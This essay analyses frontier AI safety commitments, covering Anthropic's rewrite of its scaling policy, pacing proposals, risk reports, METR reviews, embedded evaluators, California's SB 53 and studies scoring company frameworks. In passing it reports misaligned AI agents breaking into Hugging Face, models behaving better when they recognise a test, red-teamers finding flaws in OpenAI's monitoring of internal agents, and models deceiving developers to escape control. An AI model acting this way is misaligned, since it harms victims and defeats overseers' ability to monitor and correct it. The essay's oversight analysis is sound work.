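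To examine the argument with invented numbers, suppose three developers are each about to release a model with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a year's work on safeguards would cut that to 1%. Adding the figures gives a total risk of about 9%. If all three wait a year, the total falls to 3%. If only one waits, it falls to 7%, so even one developer pausing alone seems to help.

Anthropic's argument therefore also has to show that a pause would raise the other developers' risk. A developer that waits loses customers, researchers and influence, and the others may have been using its safety research or following its example. In this example, the pause breaks even if their risk rises to 4% each. At 4.5% each, the total becomes 10% and the pause has made the world more dangerous, while at 3.5% each, the total is 8% and the pause was still worthwhile.

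Nobody knows the real figures. Anthropic's conclusion depends on the belief that its presence at the frontier makes other companies' models considerably safer, and that belief is also its reason for existing. The belief may be true, since several developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but Anthropic is badly placed to judge it impartially.

The example also leaves out the effect a pause would have on others. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would be a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could prompt governments to act. A report concluding that the risk was unacceptable would not have the same effect if Anthropic published it without pausing.

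Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot persuade others that they are dangerous. Anthropic was already in that position with biological weapons. Nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped development then would look alarmist, and some competitors would take advantage of its absence.

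OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and still released Astra in early September. This is some evidence against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument, because a leading developer can evidently withstand a pause of a few weeks. Karnofsky, however, was worried about a pause of years, which he believed could be necessary to protect model weights against the best-equipped states.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

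Karnofsky defends the rewrite by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which also contained an escape clause in case rivals were careless. He accepts that many people thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he considers such promises unwise, because a company that cannot foresee the circumstances may commit itself to a sacrifice that helps nobody.

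Karnofsky also believes that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so its staff were under pressure to find that it had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. His account supports Mittelstadt's earlier worry about companies that interpret their own principles, and it suggests that a stricter promise can make a company a worse judge of whether the promise applies.

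Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise. He quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and cited the original text, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks such assurances helped make it socially acceptable to work there.

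Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a possible reading of his words, but someone deciding whether to join or support the company would hardly have read them that way. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic to the rewrite, but they also say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

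The escape clause does not settle the matter either. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic could use it only in response to a rival that had reached a dangerous threshold, and Anthropic may now get there first. Karnofsky is right that the company was allowed to change its policy, but the old promise was considerably stronger than the new ones.

Even the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise whatever the consequences. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, which he thought was much better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

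Williams and Freund reached a similar view by comparing three options. Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it in writing but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, although their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative. They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

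They also identified promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required board approval for any release above a certain level of ability. The collective action argument does not explain why these are missing. A guaranteed budget would cost far less than a year's pause, and board approval would cost almost nothing.

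Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for policy and coordination, but said the new commitments still had some force. Mowshowitz now puts little weight on Anthropic's promises and more on its actions, and he credits it for resisting the Pentagon. The difference between the two cases supports him, because Anthropic knew exactly what Hegseth wanted and the possible consequences of refusing, whereas in 2023 it had promised to pause in circumstances it could only imagine.

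### How Anthropic can change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. Anthropic kept these rules through version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest.

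Changes to the policy therefore start with the two people whose decisions it should restrain. The Trust has less power over the rules than over some of the decisions made under them. It can block a decision to go ahead that rests largely on rivals' conduct, and since April the outside reviewers Anthropic selects have needed its approval. But the board could remove both powers after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent. The Trust's right to choose directors is probably a better protection, provided the Trust uses it.

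Anthropic doesn't have to give reasons or advance notice, but it has generally given reasons. Its updates page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It has none for version 3.0, the largest change, although a comparison of such different texts might have been unreadable. The policy's own log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

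Readers had to notice for themselves that Google had deleted its list of banned applications, but anyone can download Anthropic's old and new policies, see when each took effect, and dispute the reasons for the change. This scrutiny has had at least a modest effect. After February, readers pointed out that two passages were unclear, and Anthropic reworded both in version 3.1.

Keeping old versions also lets outsiders check how Anthropic describes its smaller changes. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, saying it did so "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier text covered models that could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new text covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic lowered the harm required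 and raised the ability required, but mentioned neither change in its short summary.

A change log doesn't let outsiders object to a change beforehand or seek a remedy afterwards. Someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause can find out when the promise ended, but cannot hold the company to it. The procedure does slow revisions, since Karnofsky needed about a year of effort to get his rewrite adopted. He would like future revisions to be somewhat easier.

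### Amodei's proposals for pacing by law

If Anthropic cannot safely slow down alone, a law that slowed all its competitors would solve that problem, at least within one country. Williams and Freund had complained that the company was pushing for regulation less hard than its own argument required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave.

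Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. His argument is compatible with Anthropic's original policy, which required a pause only once a model became dangerous, but it weakens the case for treating every delay as a loss.

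Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to taking only one without waiting for others to act, which was to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Another step required companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The last was coordination with authoritarian states. Version 3.0 had similarly separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it would do only with others.

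In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier development generally. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. A fixed waiting period would be far easier to check than Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead, because nobody would need to know how advanced its rivals were.

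These proposals make it harder to dismiss the collective action argument as an excuse, since Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a law that would bind his own company too. But they are in some tension with a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave to lawmakers in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the bill would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. A government that must wait for imminent danger can do little to pace development, unless other rules allow it to act earlier.

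Critics also question Amodei's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was driving companies towards the worst outcomes but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. A law passed by Congress would partly answer his objection if the companies did not write it.

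National law would not solve the whole problem either. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is a new unilateral promise, but it depends on a change in the company's own beliefs, and Amodei names no test that would bring about that change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. By the reasoning of version 3.0, stopping unilaterally might not make the world safer even if Anthropic concluded that AI could not be built safely.

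Amodei says Anthropic has begun to follow parts of his framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise these steps over time. Until it does, the steps are promises in an essay, and the rules on board approval and the change log do not cover them. Legislation may also take a while. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have joined calls for an AI bill, but the White House may resist one.

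## Public reporting and outside checks, from voluntary updates to law

Until Congress passes a law like the one Amodei outlined, the public depends mostly on what an AI company publishes, and on the few outsiders it gives access, to tell whether it has kept its commitments. Reporting and outside access have both improved since 2018, and California law now penalizes companies for breaking some commitments.

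### Google's progress updates

From 2019 Google published an update on its AI principles roughly once a year. The updates covered staff training, new research and tools, and products that reviewers had helped to improve. Google chose the subjects and wrote the text, and it had no duty to mention a product its reviewers had rejected, a deal that executives had approved against advice, or a mistake. The updates therefore gave readers little evidence of whether the review process worked.

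Google still issues these reports, but it has dropped its list of banned applications, the part of its principles that readers could most easily have checked the reports against.

### System cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, addressed a narrower problem with a more informative kind of report. It proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. One example card, for smile-detection software, gave separate error rates by age and gender.

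OpenAI wrote in its 2022 system card for the image generator DALL·E 2 that it had taken inspiration from model cards. This makes system cards one of the few current practices with a documented origin in the period of the principles, although model cards came from a research paper and not from any company's list of values. The contents of system cards have changed along with the risks the frameworks cover, and tests for hacking, biological weapons and sabotage now fill much of a typical card.

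System cards increasingly include results from outside testers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 outside groups examined deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other abilities. But a card normally comes out with a product, and problems can occur before then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and some dangers depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the break-in supports that conclusion because one of the models involved had never been released.

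### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports partly fill this gap. Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to launch. Each report covers all of the company's released models and some that it uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

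In each report, Anthropic describes the threats it considered, its evidence and its safeguards. It also judges the remaining risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a model poses a significant risk, Anthropic must acknowledge this even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also report noteworthy departures from the safety practices it described last time. This requirement is closer to a duty to report failures than anything in Google's updates.

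Anthropic can redact the public version to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to meet legal obligations. Since July, it has had to disclose every redaction, and it aims to give a brief justification for each. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if the public version is misleading. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full text.

Outside review is compulsory only in limited cases. Anthropic must obtain a full review of a report when two conditions are met. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's researchers or has helped double the pace of AI progress. The second is that the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its model, while the chief executive,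 the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the second is met. The Trust can also request a review at any time, but Anthropic may then keep the result private.

When a full review takes place, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They also assess whether the redactions were reasonable. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but this does not cover whether its decisions were right.

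### What METR found

METR has reviewed parts of several Anthropic reports. In March 2026 it examined a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including all five redactions. METR (2026) found four of them appropriately labelled and suggested that the label on the fifth, "public safety reasons", should also mention operational security. It thought disclosing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding.

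The next review was more critical. Anthropic's February Risk Report had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what people had learned about Opus 4.6 since its release. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. Readers of Google's updates were not in a position to find such an error, report it publicly and prompt a correction.

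In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

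Both versions may be honest summaries of the same uncertain evidence, but a reader of the public one would have thought the threshold further away. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Since Anthropic had concluded that they had not, its policy apparently did not require it to show METR anything unless the Trust had asked. The policy makes review compulsory only after the company has decided whether the threshold has been crossed, which is the question on which a reviewer would be most useful.

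METR published its own study of the acceleration on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting in August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

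Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. METR was free to share its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR on the details. That is better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, but METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill to be let in again.

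### Evaluators inside the companies

By then METR had a more permanent arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six of them have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues (Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, although a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners.

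Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In the November study, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. That study began in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The next report should show whether the narrower categories leave more of the evidence unredacted.

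Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture fits that standard less clearly, since it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators similar access. Ten days later OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for assessors, one of which was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

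| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication | The host's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | No veto; redactions in narrow, agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Two reports | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
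| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with training and monitoring records | Independent, on the agreed subjects | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | One report, on released models only | Approves the staff; sees the report first and can request redactions |
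| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for analysing the inside of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds; written mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would presumably make an employee with a complaint about management hesitate. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind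 of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain its own limits an essential part of the agreement, and most of the evaluators have secured something similar. This freedom doesn't give the public the missing evidence, but it makes a refusal visible, which gives the company some reason not to refuse.

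The most important restriction is the one on Transluce, which will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and may not publish anything about that model. An evaluator bound by the same terms during the summer could not have warned the public about the unreleased model that helped break into Hugging Face. Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them. For a danger inside the company, that may be more useful than a public report if the committee is willing to overrule management.

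Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its voluntary decision to invite them, but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. OpenAI has since described its programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's promise, so the weaker White House commitments seem to have replaced it.

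Companies have real reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But access can also reveal problems that a company has missed. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about.

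None of these evaluators can stop a release, and either company could end its arrangement.

### What California requires

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. SB 53 does neither, and mostly requires developers to state their plans and follow them.

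The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The law covers considerably smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

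A large developer must first publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The state does not set the thresholds or specify what the safeguards should achieve. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text with a justification. Anthropic's procedure does not oblige it to give reasons for a change, so on this point the law requires more than the most transparent voluntary framework.

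A large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This partly answers Mittelstadt's objection to codes without enforceable obligations, because the state can enforce the code, although the company still writes it.

The Act also requires something like a system card. As Mayer Brown explains, a developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it need not have used any. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it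 uses internally, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers thefts of model weights and losses of control only if somebody is hurt or killed, and the catastrophic risks listed above only if they cause actual harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

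Under this wording, the Hugging Face break-in, one of the most alarming accidents of 2026, may have fallen outside the duty to report. Nobody was injured, so a prosecutor would have had to show that a model used deception against OpenAI itself, and OpenAI could have replied that hacking was the purpose of the test.

The Act protects whistleblowers who work on assessing or managing the risk of such incidents and reasonably believe that the company is breaking the Act or creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on what the company has done in response. The Act would have done little for the Google employees who protested against Maven or later military contracts, since they objected to the purpose of the work and most had jobs outside risk assessment and management.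 They would have had to rely on California's general employment law.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which Morrison Foerster (2025) describes as civil. Members of the public cannot sue a company for breaking its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Companies probably worry more about the publicity and the documents a lawsuit might expose.

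### The incentive to promise less

A law that lets the state fine companies for breaking their safety promises is meant to make those promises credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. Suppose one company promises to stop training if its model reaches a certain score on a biology test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models reach that score and both companies keep training, only the first has clearly broken the law, and any competent lawyer will notice this when advising on the next version.

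Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause less than two months after the Act took effect, but the timing proves little, since Karnofsky had begun pressing for the change before Newsom signed the Act. The way companies now divide their documents is better evidence of the incentive. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary framework" and handles the requirements of SB 53 in separate texts. It also says it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, not the statutory one. OpenAI also has a second document explaining how it complies with the law. This division lets a company put its ambitious aims in the voluntary document and the promises it is sure of keeping in the compliance document.

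A company can have innocent reasons for keeping separate documents. Regulators want particular subjects covered in a particular order, and a company may reasonably keep legal detail out of its main policy. A court might not accept the division anyway. The Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that this includes a voluntary policy. The Act also requires a framework to cover certain subjects, which limits how empty it can be, and a company that weakened its framework would have to publish a justification.

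These limits do not amount to a minimum standard of safety, as the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings. It wrote that it meant to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Newsom, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented the Act as a model for policy beyond the state in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

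An accusation in the law's second month showed how the law might work. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

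A court might now have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant, which before 2026 OpenAI would have decided itself. But the episode also shows that loose wording can help a defendant, and OpenAI's explanation may well have been sincere. There appears to have been no public penalty under the Act so far, although an undisclosed investigation could be under way.

### Seoul, the European Union, New York and the White House

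Four other arrangements ask for similar things with different degrees of force.

| Arrangement | What companies must do | What happens if they do not | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a framework; in the extreme case, do not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their own thresholds | Criticism | Deadline for frameworks passed in February 2025 |
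| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Write a framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents, usually obtain outside evaluation | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine dates from August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Duties close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
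| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | No stated penalty | Deadline for auditors 31 December 2026 |

The Seoul commitments make the boldest promise in the table but have the weakest means of enforcing it. They did get companies to write frameworks, and California's law then made it possible to hold companies to the frameworks they already had.

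The EU's Code is formally voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and one that refuses must show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because officials and outside experts drafted the Code, a company cannot reduce its duties just by rewriting its own framework, which makes the Code a better answer than SB 53 to companies' incentive to promise less. Much of what companies report under the Code goes to the AI Office and not to the public.

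New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, so a company that complies with SB 53 should need only modest additions to comply in New York. The most visible differences are New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

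The White House accord is the newest and the least defined. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year. OpenAI already counts its embedded assessors towards the accord, although Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and covers one set of tests, which makes it much narrower than a financial audit. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

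## Studies that scored what companies promised and did

A single company's case may not be typical, so studies that judge many people or companies by the same criteria are useful. Jobin and her co-authors tallied the contents of AI principles, but nobody seems to have measured the principles' effects inside a company in those years. The closest evidence from the period is an experiment with a professional code of ethics.

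### An experiment with a professional code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. Each description offered two courses of action, and participants could also answer that they were unsure. In one, they could copy company data to a personal drive and continue working at home, or stay late at the office.

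Participants had to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any vignette, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and polluted less during it. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 said they would write software of this kind, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see the code.

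Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards had agreed to write the software, and the other students were significantly more willing. But the researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In a vignette about collecting users' data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those who did not, but there were so few students that even this gap could be due to chance. The students also only said what they would do, and real dilemmas usually offer more than two options. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies of other occupations that did find fewer unethical decisions where people had a code.

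The result is only indirect evidence about corporate principles, because the ACM wrote its code for individual professionals and the participants made their decisions with no reviewer or manager to answer to. Google and Microsoft had review bodies that could change or stop a project even if the engineers had never read the principles. The experiment is therefore evidence against publishing a list and expecting employees to act on it, but not against a review like the one Google set up in 2018. The control group had also received a vague statement of values, so the experiment found that a detailed code had no measurable advantage over a vague one when nobody enforced it.

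### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

For frontier safety frameworks, the most detailed scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

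The criteria come from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, which adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. A company first states how much risk it will accept. It then chooses measurements that would show whether the risk is rising and whether its safeguards are working. These form an if-then commitment: if a risk measurement reaches a numerical threshold, the corresponding safeguard measurement must reach one too. The approach also requires someone other than the developers to check the work.

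| Part of the assessment | What the framework should explain | Median score | Score from combining the best marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds known and unknown dangers, and how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and what measurements call for a response | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use, and how it will check them | 21% | 54% |
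| Risk governance | Who decides, who audits, and what outsiders learn | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, "at least qualitatively", for every risk it covers. The company could define it as a number of deaths for biological weapons and an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or it could describe a scenario. A company that covers both risks but promises only to keep them "acceptable" would earn about 10% on the study's scale, because it mentions the idea without giving a limit. If it then described the worst biological outcome it was prepared to risk, it would earn partial credit, perhaps 25% or 50%, because it would still have no limit for cyberattacks. A high mark would require a clear limit for both.

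All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. OpenAI, for instance, says that it tracks dangers that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but not how likely such harm may become before the company stops. If a company does not write down how much risk it accepts, outsiders have to infer this from its safeguards, and they will have trouble noticing when the company starts to accept more.

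Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores. Frontier AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades, largely by learning from accidents, and the researchers deliberately chose a standard that nobody yet meets. This is a good explanation for the scores in risk analysis, because nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Even a framework that combined every company's best answers would score only 39% in that area.

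It is a poor explanation for the low governance scores. A company can appoint a risk officer or give its internal auditors a role without advances in the science of AI. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median company would have tripled its overall score by copying its competitors' best practices.

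The study has limits that matter when comparing companies. It scores only the text of each framework, so a company with careful practices and a short framework does badly, while one that breaks detailed promises does well. The study notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. It checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. It also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the duty to pause, so the 34% does not apply to the current version. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

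### Whether the promises got weaker

A single score cannot show whether a framework is getting stronger or weaker. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting each as a strengthening gives about 250 changes for the better and 230 for the worse. But both counts give a promise to publish a summary the same weight as a promise to stop training, so neither shows whether the frameworks as a whole bind companies less than before.

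Zhu's other finding matters more for accountability. He compared each revision with the company's own explanation of it, such as a change log or blog post. For 64% of material changes, companies did not tell readers which commitment had changed and in what direction. The figure falls to 30% if a general reference to the type of commitment counts as disclosure. By the stricter standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

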